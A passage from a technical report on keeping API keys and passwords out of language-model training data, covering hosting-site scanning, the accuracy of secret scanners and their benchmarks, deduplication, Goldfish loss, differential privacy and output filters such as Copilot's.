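A key that appears only in tool output is therefore much less likely to end up memorized. But if the agent copies the key into its next command, the model does train on it. The developers' other filters for agent sessions seem to have done little to remove secrets. In an early snapshot, the filters removed 8,935 sessions, all but 16 because the run was unfinished or stuck in a loop. The developers may have redacted secrets in the sessions they kept, but they don't describe doing so.

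### Scanning by hosting sites

Hosting sites can keep secrets from being published where crawlers could copy them. GitHub's push protection checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it contains a secret in a known format. GitHub turned this on by default for public repositories in early 2024, though developers can override the block. Push protection works best for keys with a distinctive prefix and does little for ordinary passwords.

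GitGuardian still found millions of new secrets in public commits in 2025. Push protection may have kept that number down, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it. It also doesn't protect keys already in a repository.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with TruffleHog and emails the uploader if it finds a working secret. This helps uploaders who leak their own keys. But most of the working secrets in the site's datasets come from material that uploaders scraped from other people, so the warning usually goes to someone who can't revoke the key and may not know whose it is. The site could do more by reporting such keys to the services that issued them.

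Dataset publishers can also let people remove their own code. BigCode runs a website where developers can check whether The Stack includes their repositories and ask to have them removed. Only 44 people had opted out by the time BigCode prepared StarCoder's data. Some of them said their code contained personal information. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that opting out doesn't remove copies of the code in other people's repositories. Someone who doesn't know they leaked a key also has no reason to opt out.

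BigCode publishes both the original Stack, which users had downloaded 50,200 times by May 2023, and the redacted StarCoderData. It gives the 12,000 labelled files only to researchers it approves. Those files contain a ready-made list of personal data, but anyone who accepts The Stack's terms can make a much longer list by running a secret scanner on it.

### Official guidance

Official guidance has mostly treated the problem as a privacy issue. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that an AI model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The opinion lists filtering the training data as one relevant safeguard. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the US standards agency NIST suggests testing whether a model reveals training data or confidential information. Following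 either document would probably reduce leaks of secrets, but neither sets a standard for finding keys and passwords in training data.

Rules about personal data cover only some secrets. A person's email password is clearly personal, but a company's payment key identifies a project and may not relate to any individual. A developer could therefore follow the privacy rules and still train a model on thousands of working keys. This gap probably helps explain why many pipelines look for email addresses and bank account numbers but not for API keys.

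## How accurate secret scanners are

A developer who searches training data for secrets depends on a scanner that makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some secrets and flags some harmless strings. *Recall* is the share of real secrets that the scanner finds, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are real secrets. Let TP be the number of secrets it flags, FP the number of harmless strings it flags and FN the number of secrets it misses. Then

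precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a dataset contains 100 secrets, and a scanner flags 200 strings, 80 of which are secrets. The scanner's recall is 80%, its precision is 40%, and its F1 score is about 53%. F1 gives missed secrets and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit a developer who cares much more about one of them.

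### Format patterns

A format pattern describes the shape of a string, such as a fixed prefix followed by 35 letters or digits. Such patterns work well for services that give their keys a distinctive prefix. For keys without one, the scanner usually also requires a keyword nearby, such as the name of the service. SecretSifter, a scanner for live web traffic, has 134 rules for distinctive formats and 52 that need a keyword (Gorijala, 2026).

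*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) examined 50 false alarms and 50 misses from each of nine scanners. Many false alarms came from loose patterns. One rule for GitLab tokens flagged part of a web address in GitLab's manual because that part had the right length and came soon after the word "gitlab". Even a precise pattern can match a dummy key, such as a genuine prefix followed by a row of ones.

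Most misses had simple causes. A scanner can't find a type of key it has no rule for, and the developers of some scanners rarely add rules. The scanner ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most real secrets.

### Measures of randomness

Other rules look for strings that seem random. They usually calculate Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

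where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The scanner flags a string if H exceeds a threshold, which is 3.5 bits per character by default in SecretSifter.

This method is bad at finding short secrets. A string of n characters scores at most log₂ n, so one of 11 characters can't score above 3.46. A threshold of 3.5 on its own would miss every password of 11 characters or fewer, no matter how random. A four-digit door code scores at most 2.

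Long harmless strings often get high scores for randomness. In one example from Basak and colleagues, TruffleHog scored a random-looking string at 4.08 and "ThisIsAReallyLongString" at 4.11. Commit IDs, which are hashes, also caused many false alarms.

### Trial logins

A scanner can also send a suspected key to the service that issued it. For an Amazon cloud key, TruffleHog looks up which account the key belongs to, a request that changes nothing in the account.

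In the nine-scanner comparison, the login test raised TruffleHog's precision from 6% to 90% but cut its alerts from about 91,000 to 611. At that precision, about 550 of the alerts would have been correct, compared with 5,426 without the test. Presumably most of the other correct alerts were for secrets that no longer worked or were of a type that TruffleHog couldn't test. The test also misses a working key if the service is unreachable at the time. The remaining false alarms included made-up server addresses that contained a password.

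### Trained models that read the context

A trained model can use the surrounding text to tell a real password from a sample one. Some models only classify candidates found by a pattern, typically using a few hundred characters around each one. They can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the pattern missed. Others, including StarPII, process the whole text and label each token as part of a secret or not. They can find a password in any format if the surrounding text indicates that it is one.

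Both designs can mistake hashes and placeholders for secrets, and both do worse when there is little context or the format is new. The same string can also get different labels in different files.

### SecretBench and CredData

To measure recall, researchers need a collection in which they already know where the secrets are. The two main ones are SecretBench and CredData.

For *SecretBench*, Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) searched public GitHub code with 761 patterns, 751 of them from the open-source scanner TruffleHog. They excluded inactive and hobby projects, then chose 818 repositories that together covered many types of secret. TruffleHog and Gitleaks, another open-source scanner, found 97,479 candidate secrets in the full histories of these repositories.

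Two researchers judged every candidate from the string and the code around it, and labelled 15,084 as true secrets. They didn't test whether any of the secrets worked, so "true" means the secret looked genuine to them. The two researchers agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their differences by discussion. They also emailed the developers responsible for 200 candidates. Of the 56 who replied, 44 fully agreed with the label, 6 disagreed and 6 weren't sure.

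SecretBench contains only secrets that TruffleHog or Gitleaks found, so its recall figures give the share of those secrets that a scanner finds, not the share of all secrets. This favours the two tools and any scanner with similar patterns. It can also make other scanners look less precise than they are, because Basak and colleagues counted an alert as false if it matched no true secret in SecretBench, even if it was a real password that both tools had missed.

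CredData comes from Samsung. According to Biringa and Kul, the company took popular GitHub repositories on 181 topics, searched them for words associated with credentials, ran several open scanners and reviewed the results by hand. CredData therefore also can't include secrets that neither the keywords nor the scanners picked up. It has 19.5 million lines of code and 4,583 true credentials. About 30% of these are passwords, compared with 1% in SecretBench, which makes CredData a harder test for scanners that rely on fixed formats.

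### Results for common scanners

The table compares results from SecretBench, CredData and a collection of GitHub issue reports. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built the issue report collection in *IssueGuard*, using the same 761 patterns as SecretBench. Each cell gives precision, then recall. The scanner versions differ, and the CredData result for TruffleHog is for a variant called Truffle Hog3.

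| Scanner | SecretBench | CredData | Issue reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46%, 88% | 53%, 24% | 49%, 90% |
| TruffleHog, no login test | 6%, 52% | 25%, 1% | 55%, 94% |
| GitHub's secret scanner | 75%, 36% | – | – |
| ggshield | 19%, 46% | – | – |
| SpectralOps | Under 1%, 67% | – | – |
| detect-secrets | – | 14%, 38% | – |
| CredSweeper | – | 92%, 81% | – |

Gitleaks finds about nine in ten of the secrets in the two collections that began with TruffleHog's patterns, but only a quarter of those in CredData. The higher figure probably applies only to secrets with a recognizable format. CredSweeper does by far the best on CredData, but Samsung develops both the scanner and the dataset, so the result needs to be confirmed on data from another source.

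All the scanners tested on CredData classify 99.9% of cases correctly. This accuracy figure is almost useless for judging them, because only about one line in 4,200 contains a credential, so a scanner that never flagged anything would score just as well.

Biringa and Kul report an even higher F1 score for their model, 0.985 in a single run. But they trained and tested it on sorting credentials into eight types, with no category for harmless strings. The score therefore doesn't show how well the model would find credentials in ordinary code, and it isn't comparable with the other scores.

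Scanners also have trouble with code from live websites. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) tested nine scanners on JavaScript from one organization's web applications, using 194 credentials that a language model and a human analyst had identified. TruffleHog found 37%, even with six extra rules for the most common types in the set. On a subset of 129 credentials, those rules raised the share it found from 7% to 50%. SecretFinder produced 63 correct alerts and 1,402 false ones, mostly because the code was full of random-looking identifiers.

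SecretSifter came first, with 78% recall and 86% precision, but Gorijala wrote the tool, and the published results are inconsistent. The counts by credential type imply that SecretSifter found 189 of the 194 credentials, while the overall count is 151. Gorijala attributes the difference to some credentials having several labels, but the numbers of credentials in each type add up to exactly 194, so none can have been counted twice.

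### StarPII by type of item

Li and colleagues tested StarPII on 4,000 labelled examples before using it to clean StarCoder's data.

| Type of item | Number in test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1,742 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| IP address | 521 | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Name | 1,298 | 86% | 97% | 92% |
| Password | 148 | 71% | 96% | 82% |
| Key | 118 | 62% | 81% | 70% |
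| Username | 346 | 52% | 75% | 61% |

StarPII was weaker on keys and passwords than on most personal details. The test included only 118 keys, so the margin of error for their recall is about 7 percentage points either way. Some labels were also wrong. In a sample that the researchers checked, only 78% of the strings that crowd workers had marked as keys were keys. The team measured these scores before adding fixed rules to reduce false alarms.

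The patterns from SantaCoder, which relied on detect-secrets, found 49% of the keys with a precision of only 3.6%. Ben Allal and colleagues had earlier measured almost 80% precision and similar recall for the same approach, but their test had only 34 keys. Li and colleagues found that detect-secrets raised many false alarms in languages that the earlier test hardly covered, such as Go and C#, so a scanner's performance on three programming languages is evidently a poor guide to how it will do on thirty.

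StarPII also does badly outside code. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) tested it on ordinary text containing personal details. On some kinds of text, it found nothing in up to 70% of cases, while Microsoft's Presidio found nothing in at most 6%. The test covered personal details in general, but it suggests caution about using StarPII on web pages and documentation, which BigCode did for StarCoder2.

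### Language models as detectors

The best published scores come from language models that classify candidate strings from SecretBench as secrets or harmless. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 24,000 candidates and tested it on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. It missed 37 secrets and wrongly flagged 4 harmless strings. GPT-4o, given a few examples in the prompt but not fine-tuned, reached 93% precision and 95% recall.

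The fine-tuned model's score may be too high. SecretBench's 15,084 true secrets include only 4,014 different strings, and the researchers describe no step to remove duplicates before splitting the data at random. Many test secrets were therefore probably also in the training set, and the model may have memorized them.

Some of the 37 misses came from differing definitions of a secret. For example, SecretBench labels certain public keys as sensitive, but the researchers had told the model to treat them as harmless.

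Language models do much worse when they have to find the secrets themselves. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open models on reviewing Python files for security flaws. All three commonly reported the "dotenv" pattern as a hard-coded secret. In this pattern, a program loads its keys from a separate file, which is a standard way to avoid hard-coding them.

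Speed is another obstacle, since those models took about a minute per file. The fine-tuned Llama model took 0.19 seconds per candidate on one graphics card, and at that rate a billion candidates would take about 53,000 hours. StarPII, a much smaller model, took only 800 hours to scan all of StarCoder's data.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model that OpenAI released for finding personal details and secrets. Like StarPII, the model labels every token in a text. It uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters for each token, so it can run on a laptop.

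| CredData labels | Precision (tokens) | Recall (tokens) | F1 (tokens) | F1 (whole secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2% | 61.7% |
| Corrected | 75.0% | 96.5% | 84.4% | 62.4% |

For the corrected version, a larger model reviewed the strings that Privacy Filter had flagged but CredData hadn't labelled as secrets, and the team excluded any that seemed to be missing a label. These exclusions hardly changed the scores, so missing labels explain few of the false alarms. The team didn't correct the labels of secrets that Privacy Filter had missed.

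The recall of 96.5% is a share of tokens, not of secrets. A private key can run to hundreds of tokens and a password to three or four, so a detector could miss many passwords and still score well. The score for whole secrets can understate performance, because it penalizes the model for getting the start or end of a secret slightly wrong. Neither score measures the share of secrets that Privacy Filter would make unusable.

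In another test, De Bourcy and colleagues generated short texts containing made-up secrets. Privacy Filter found 71% of the secrets when an explanation such as "my password is" came first, 42% when the explanation came afterwards and 36% when there was none. Because the model relies on context, it could easily miss a key that stands alone on a web page. It raised almost no false alarms in this test. Users can adjust it to find more secrets, but it will then raise more false alarms.

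### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends heavily on how rare secrets are. Suppose that 1 string in 10,000 is a secret, and that a scanner has 90% recall and flags 1% of harmless strings. In 10 million strings, there are 1,000 secrets, and the scanner finds 900 of them. It also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless strings. Its precision is

900 / (900 + 99,990) = 0.9%,

so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. For half the flags to be right, the scanner could flag only about 1 harmless string in 11,000.

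This problem is easy to miss in test results because test sets contain far more secrets than ordinary data. Even the fine-tuned Llama model, which raised 4 false alarms in 1,500 harmless strings, would have a precision of only about 3.5% if 1 string in 10,000 were a secret. In practice, the model would be given only strings that had already matched a pattern, and secrets are much more common among those.

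Rahman and colleagues' detector, IssueGuard, had 92% precision on its benchmark, where 11% of the candidate strings were secrets. On issue reports from 178 real repositories, its precision fell to 51%, though recall was still 87%. The published averages imply that about 2% of the candidates in those reports were secrets and that IssueGuard flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. The percentages for the real repositories are rough, because they would fit a sample with as few as 30 secrets.

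A security team can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but nobody reviews the flags in training data, so false alarms change what the model learns. In the example above, redaction would replace nearly 100,000 harmless strings to remove 900 secrets. Discarding every flagged file would be far worse. If each file had 100 strings and false alarms occurred at random, about 63% of clean files would contain at least one false alarm and be lost.

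### The trade-off for a training pipeline

Replacing a harmless hash does a model little harm, so a developer who redacts secrets can accept many false alarms in exchange for higher recall. At the precision measured in StarCoder's test, StarPII would replace about 0.6 harmless strings for every real key, and detect-secrets about 27. A developer who drops whole files should drop only those that a stricter test also flags.

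The kind of false alarm matters as well as the number. Scattered mistakes do little harm because the training data still contains plenty of undamaged examples, but a consistent mistake could remove a useful pattern altogether. For instance, if a detector always flagged dotenv code, redaction would damage examples of a habit that keeps keys out of published code.

Recall also depends on whether a repeated secret is counted once or every time it appears. In the SecretBench comparison, TruffleHog found 52% of the distinct secrets but only 31% of their appearances. A security team may need only one alert to cancel a key, but a developer cleaning training data has to remove every copy. Once a scanner has found a long random key, the developer could search the dataset for that exact string and redact it everywhere. This wouldn't work for a password like "admin", which is also an ordinary word in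 code.

Running several scanners would catch more secrets, but the combined results would also include each scanner's false alarms. In the SecretBench dataset, TruffleHog found 334 secrets that both Gitleaks and SpectralOps missed.

### May a developer try strangers' keys?

Trial logins are useful because they show which leaks are urgent. Leon's scan of Common Crawl used them and led to the cancellation of several thousand working keys. A trial login can be limited to a request that identifies the account without reading any of the owner's files.

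But the person running the scan is still using someone else's credential without permission. Many countries outlaw unauthorized access to computers, and publishing a key by mistake probably doesn't count as giving permission. It is less clear how these laws apply to a single identity check. Trying a password on a private person's email account, or connecting to a stranger's database, is harder to defend than asking a large company whether a key is valid. Repeated failed logins can also lock the owner out or set off an alarm.

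A developer who only wants to clean training data has little reason to take this risk. Redacting a dead key does almost no harm, so the developer doesn't need to know whether a key works. A failed login is also a bad reason to keep a string, since the service may have been offline or reachable only from inside a company.

Testing secrets by logging in is more useful for an audit, which has to count the live secrets that remain, but there are less intrusive options. For database passwords, *RiskHarvester* (Basak, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the danger without logging in, based on the type of data in the database and whether its server address seems reachable. This can help decide which leaks to deal with first, though it can't show that a password works.

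The best way to check a suspected API key is to send it to the issuer, which can look it up in its own records and cancel it. Nobody else then has to test the key by logging in. GitHub already sends suspected keys to companies in its scanning programme, which had 66 members in 2023, and dataset developers could do the same. Door codes and passwords to private servers usually have no central issuer, so the developer would have to redact them and, where possible, tell the owner.

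## Deduplication and training methods that reduce memorization

Scanners miss some secrets, so developers also need ways to stop a model from memorizing the ones that remain. The most common is deduplication, which removes repeated text because models memorize it most readily. It removes repeats of every kind, so it doesn't have to recognize a secret.

### How software finds duplicates

Exact deduplication hashes each document and keeps one document per hash. It is fast, but changing a single character produces a different hash, so some developers hash smaller units. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that the creators of C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, hashed paragraphs.

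Near-duplicate detection searches for documents that are almost the same. For example, the notices "the side door code changes every Monday morning" and "the side door code changes every Friday morning" each contain seven pairs of neighbouring words. They share five pairs and have nine different pairs between them. Their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shared pairs divided by the number of different pairs, is 5/9, or about 0.56.

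Comparing every document with every other would take far too long, so a method called MinHash gives each document a short signature. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to each word pair, and the software keeps the lowest number in each document. If the lowest of the nine numbers goes to "every Monday", which is only in the first notice, the two notices have different minimums. If another hash function gives its lowest number to "door code", which is in both notices, the minimums match. The chance of a match is 5/9, the same as the Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches over many hash functions is a good estimate of it.

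Lee and colleagues used runs of five words and 9,000 hash functions, in 450 groups of 20. Two documents became candidates if all 20 minimums matched in at least one group. For a similarity of s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰,

which is 99.5% at s = 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and only 0.4% for the two notices. The software then checked each candidate pair more carefully. Cheaper settings miss more duplicates. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, lists one with 14 groups of nine, which would catch about 87% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8.

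Two documents can also differ overall but share a long passage. To find such passages, software joins all the documents into one text and builds a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Entries that start the same way sit side by side, as "ana" and "anana" do, so comparing neighbours reveals every repeated passage.

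Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after checking 25-token matches by hand, finding no false positives, and doubling the length to be safe. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that the 50-token threshold is still in use. It also describes a project that applied MinHash to both single code files and whole repositories.

### How much deduplication helps

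To measure the effect on memorization, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One used the original C4, one used C4 without near-duplicate documents (3% of the total), and one used C4 without repeated passages (7% of the tokens). Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows how much of this output was copied from the training data in passages of 50 tokens or more.

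| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After one pass through the data, models trained on deduplicated text copied about a tenth as much as models trained on the original C4. The gap narrowed after the second pass, when the models had seen every remaining text twice. The models trained on deduplicated text also copied more when the prompt came from a document with duplicates in the original C4.

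Removing the repeated passages took less than 13 hours on one 96-core machine, while training a model took more than five days on specialized chips. The models trained on deduplicated data generally predicted new text as well as the model trained on the original data, and sometimes better.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each 100-character sequence appeared in the training data and how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generated it without a prompt. The models generated a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. A proportional increase would have been only tenfold.

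Output therefore rose roughly with the cube of the number of copies, at least over this range, so halving the copies could cut output by a factor of about eight. Carlini and colleagues found a gentler, log-linear pattern, but they instead measured how many passages a model could finish when given the start.

Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million texts from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original C4 dataset reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data. The one trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

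These results come from web prose, because C4's creators had tried to remove code. Kandpal and colleagues write that it is unclear whether duplication explains most successful extraction from models trained on code.

### Copies that are almost the same

Later research has shown that near-copies also add to memorization. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) tested this by planting 100-token passages, along with altered copies, in the training data of four small models and calculating how many exact copies would have produced the same memorization. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. Even with half the tokens replaced, it counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

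Memorization depended much more on shared wording than on shared meaning. A paraphrase contributed at most 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, and paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more.

Near-copies are common even in cleaned data. Researchers searched SlimPajama, a collection from which developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked passages that still had about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each had about 4,000 more copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Removing 50-token matches would still have left about 2,500 copies of each passage within 20 edits. The researchers chose these passages because they were heavily repeated, so they are not typical of the collection.

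An earlier version of the study, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), showed that replacing four evenly spread tokens in a 100-token passage could be enough to avoid a 50-token match. Because models learn so much from near-copies, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a passage should count as training data if a near-copy of it was in the training set.

How much near-duplicate pages help a model memorize a secret depends on which tokens differ between them. Hundreds of pages that contain the same key and differ only in the company's name all help the model memorize the key. If the pages share a template but each has its own key, they mostly teach the model the template, and it may then produce invented secrets in the right place without having memorized any real ones. Shilov and colleagues changed tokens at random, so their results don't separate these cases.

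### Why a repeated key can survive

Suppose two 500-word pages share only a 12-word snippet of code that contains an API key. Each page has 496 five-word runs, and eight of these appear in both, so the pages' similarity is 8/984, or 0.8%. MinHash would almost certainly not match them. If the snippet is 40 tokens long, the search for repeated passages would miss it too. Deduplication could therefore leave the key in thousands of such pages.

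Lowering the threshold far enough to catch short snippets would damage ordinary text. In the datasets that Lee and colleagues studied, about 90% of tokens were in a run of fewer than ten tokens that also occurred elsewhere. A threshold of 20 or 30 tokens would do less harm but still miss some keys and nearly all passwords.

When deduplication works, it usually leaves one copy of the repeated string. That would be a large improvement for the key that Leon found 57,029 times, but a developer who knows that a string is a key has no reason to keep any copies.

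The experiments on C4 can't show how well deduplication works for keys. Lee and colleagues counted only copied passages of at least 50 tokens. Kandpal and colleagues used 400-character sequences in their deduplication test so that none would be shorter than 50 tokens. A Google API key has fewer than 40 characters, so a model could have output many such keys without affecting either result. Lee and colleagues also warn that deduplication is not enough to remove private data such as bank passwords.

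### Counting each secret across the whole collection

A better method for secrets is to search the whole collection for each string a scanner flagged, count the matches and redact them all.

A suffix array makes the search fast because its sorted order groups all occurrences of a string together. The array should be built from the original characters rather than tokens, because the same key can split into different tokens after a quotation mark than after an equals sign.

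With this method, the scanner has to recognize only one copy of a key, and the search finds the rest. If the scanner had a 30% chance of recognizing each copy, independently of the others, it would recognize at least one of ten copies 97% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a scanner that has no rule for a key's format will miss every copy. The gain should be greater for scanners that rely on context, since one page may label a key clearly while another doesn't.

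The counts would also show which strings most need a manual check, because a very common string could be either a sample key or a real key from a popular template.

The search doesn't work for common words or short codes, so the developer would have to redact a four-digit door code only where the text says what it opens. The list of secrets is itself dangerous, so the developer would need to protect it and delete it afterwards.

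BigCode and NVIDIA, which describe some of the most thorough searches for secrets, don't mention counting how often each secret appears across the collection. This is feasible, because Leon recorded how many pages each live key appeared on in an entire Common Crawl archive.

### Can a model memorize a key it has seen once?

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of exact and near copies explains most memorization in heavily duplicated fine-tuning data, which is some evidence for relying on deduplication. But the study's main experiments remove those copies first and still find memorized text.

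Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for passages that two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, had memorized after seeing them once. Both models were trained on deduplicated data. The researchers chose passages that were hard to compress, gave the model 32 tokens from each and compared its output with the next 64. The models had not memorized the vast majority of these passages, but the few they had memorized tended to stay memorized as training continued.

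Some passages that the model seemed to have forgotten came back, although it hadn't seen them again. The researchers could also recover such passages by adding a little random noise to the model's parameters. These results make it riskier to follow the *Hubble* experiments' suggestion of putting sensitive data early in training, because a secret that the model no longer outputs may still be recoverable.

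These passages may not have been unique. Duan and colleagues counted a passage as repeated only if at least 30 tokens matched. Their published examples include a chat bot's stock reply and a website disclaimer, which probably exist in many slightly different versions. Shilov and colleagues showed that a model can learn a passage from such near-copies. A randomly generated key has no near-copies, so a model cannot learn it this way.

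Researchers disagree about whether complex text is easier to memorize. Duan and colleagues found that models needed fewer repetitions to memorize simple, compressible text, which suggests that random keys are relatively hard to memorize. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) reports that about 79% of memorized samples had low redundancy, meaning they contained little predictable text. This seems to conflict with Duan and colleagues' finding, but the figure alone doesn't show that such text is more likely to be memorized, because most of the samples that weren't memorized may also have had low redundancy.

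Deduplication also helps little if a developer trains on the same data many times. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the amount of training text a model output, regardless of how many copies of the text were in the data. If that pattern continued, ten passes would produce nearly 40 times as much as one. Repeated passes are a particular concern in fine-tuning.

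Liu and colleagues suggest that careless deduplication could increase the risk of extraction, because removing near-copies makes the remaining text more unusual, and unusual text was one of the two kinds most at risk in their tests. But they didn't test this by training a model on deduplicated data. When Lee and colleagues trained on deduplicated data, copying fell sharply.

Deduplication greatly reduces the copying of long, repeated passages, with little downside. Its effect on short secrets is mostly unmeasured, and it can't be relied on to remove them.

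### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Other methods change the training itself, so they can also protect secrets that nobody has detected. One is *Goldfish loss*, which Hans, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024). Ordinary training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token. Goldfish loss leaves out a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four. The model still receives these tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each omitted token and will probably make a mistake.

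In a deliberately extreme test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model could reproduce 84 of the articles word for word when trained with the ordinary loss, but none when one token in four was left out of the loss. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, but a developer who leaves out a quarter of the tokens needs a third more text to train on the same number of tokens.

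Goldfish loss should protect random keys especially well. Suppose again that a key has 35 tokens, each of which is one of 64 symbols. About nine of them would be left out of the loss. Even if the model gave a 99% probability to each of the other tokens, its chance of outputting the whole key would be about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶. A four-digit door code might be a single token, which would have a 75% chance of getting no protection.

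Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training loss. It has to leave out the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model could learn from one copy what it missed in another. It therefore decides whether to leave out each token by hashing the tokens just before it (13 in the original experiments), so exact copies of a passage get the same gaps. But if a key follows different text in each file, the gaps in its first 13 tokens will vary, and the model may eventually learn all 13. Only the tokens after those keep the same gaps, so a password of 13 tokens or fewer would have no lasting protection.

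The developers of Apertus, the open Swiss model, used a milder version in pretraining. It left out about 2% of tokens, chosen by hashing the previous 50. At that rate, a 25-token key has about a 60% chance of having no gaps in a given copy, and any gaps would change with the surrounding text. These settings may work well against the copying of long passages, but they offer little protection for a key pasted into many files.

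Once a developer has found a key, redacting it is simpler and safer than leaving all of its tokens out of the loss, since the model doesn't need the key in its input.

Another method, Memorization Sinks, is designed to store memorized text where developers can later remove it. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the method activates a separate set of neurons for each sequence during training. A key that appears in many sequences would presumably be harder to isolate, because it would not be stored in any single set of neurons.

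### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of data can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single unit, such as one document. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the unit can change the probability of any outcome, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Training software usually meets this condition by limiting each unit's influence on every update and adding random noise.

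How well differential privacy protects a secret depends on the unit it is applied to. If the unit is one document, the guarantee covers a key that appears in one document. For a key in k documents, the guarantee is weaker, because ε grows to k × ε and δ grows too. Kandpal and colleagues therefore say that deduplication is still necessary with differential privacy.

A theorem that Liu and colleagues quote turns this into a limit on extraction. If someone could guess a secret with probability p₀ without the model, then the chance of guessing it with the model is at most

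e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ.

The table applies this formula with ε = 2 for each unit, ignoring δ. It gives the highest chance that the guarantee allows for one guess, which may be far above the real chance.

| Units containing the secret | Total ε | Random four-digit door code | Random 210-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07% | Less than 1 in 10⁶² |
| 5 | 10 | 69% | Less than 1 in 10⁵⁸ |
| 73 | 146 | Almost 100% | 61% |

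The guarantee protects a long key well if the key appears in only a few units, though in practice δ may set a higher limit than the table shows. A door code loses most of its protection after a few copies. The key on 57,029 pages would have no useful guarantee.

The gap Liu and colleagues found between membership inference and extraction also applies to differential privacy, which doesn't stop a model from outputting a string that was predictable before training. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails with differential privacy, extraction fell, but making ε smaller brought only limited further reductions, especially for strings of ten tokens.

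The main test of differential privacy in pretraining is VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Its privacy guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google prompted the model with 50-token passages from the training data and detected no memorization of the next 50 tokens. This test, like those on C4, would not show whether the model had memorized a shorter string.

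The training method made VaultGemma much less capable. Google describes it as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. It answered about 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered about 40%. Some of that loss is unavoidable with this method, because a model that can't learn much from any single sequence will also miss facts that appear only once.

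Differential privacy may be more practical for a company that wants to fine-tune a model on its own code. PrivCode, published in December 2025, first trains a model on the private code with differential privacy and uses it to generate artificial code. It then fine-tunes a larger model on only the artificial code, which recovers some of the lost quality without weakening the privacy guarantee. But a company's projects often contain the same password in several files, so the company would still need to find and redact repeated secrets before training.

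## Blocking, unlearning and revoking secrets after training

If a model has already learned a secret, cleaning the training data doesn't help unless the developer trains the model again. Output filters and refusal training stop a model from revealing some secrets but don't remove them from the model. Unlearning tries to remove them. Revoking a secret leaves the model unchanged but makes the secret useless to anyone who gets it.

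### Output filters

Copilot has an optional filter that compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of the surrounding code, with public code on GitHub and hides suggestions that match or nearly match. In the summer of 2023, Huang and colleagues compared Copilot's output with the filter off and on.

| Result | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible secrets | 2,702 | 1,396 |
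| Share matching the key removed from the file | 4% | 2% |
| Share matching another key on GitHub | 4% | 3% |
| Memorized secrets | 200 | About 70 |

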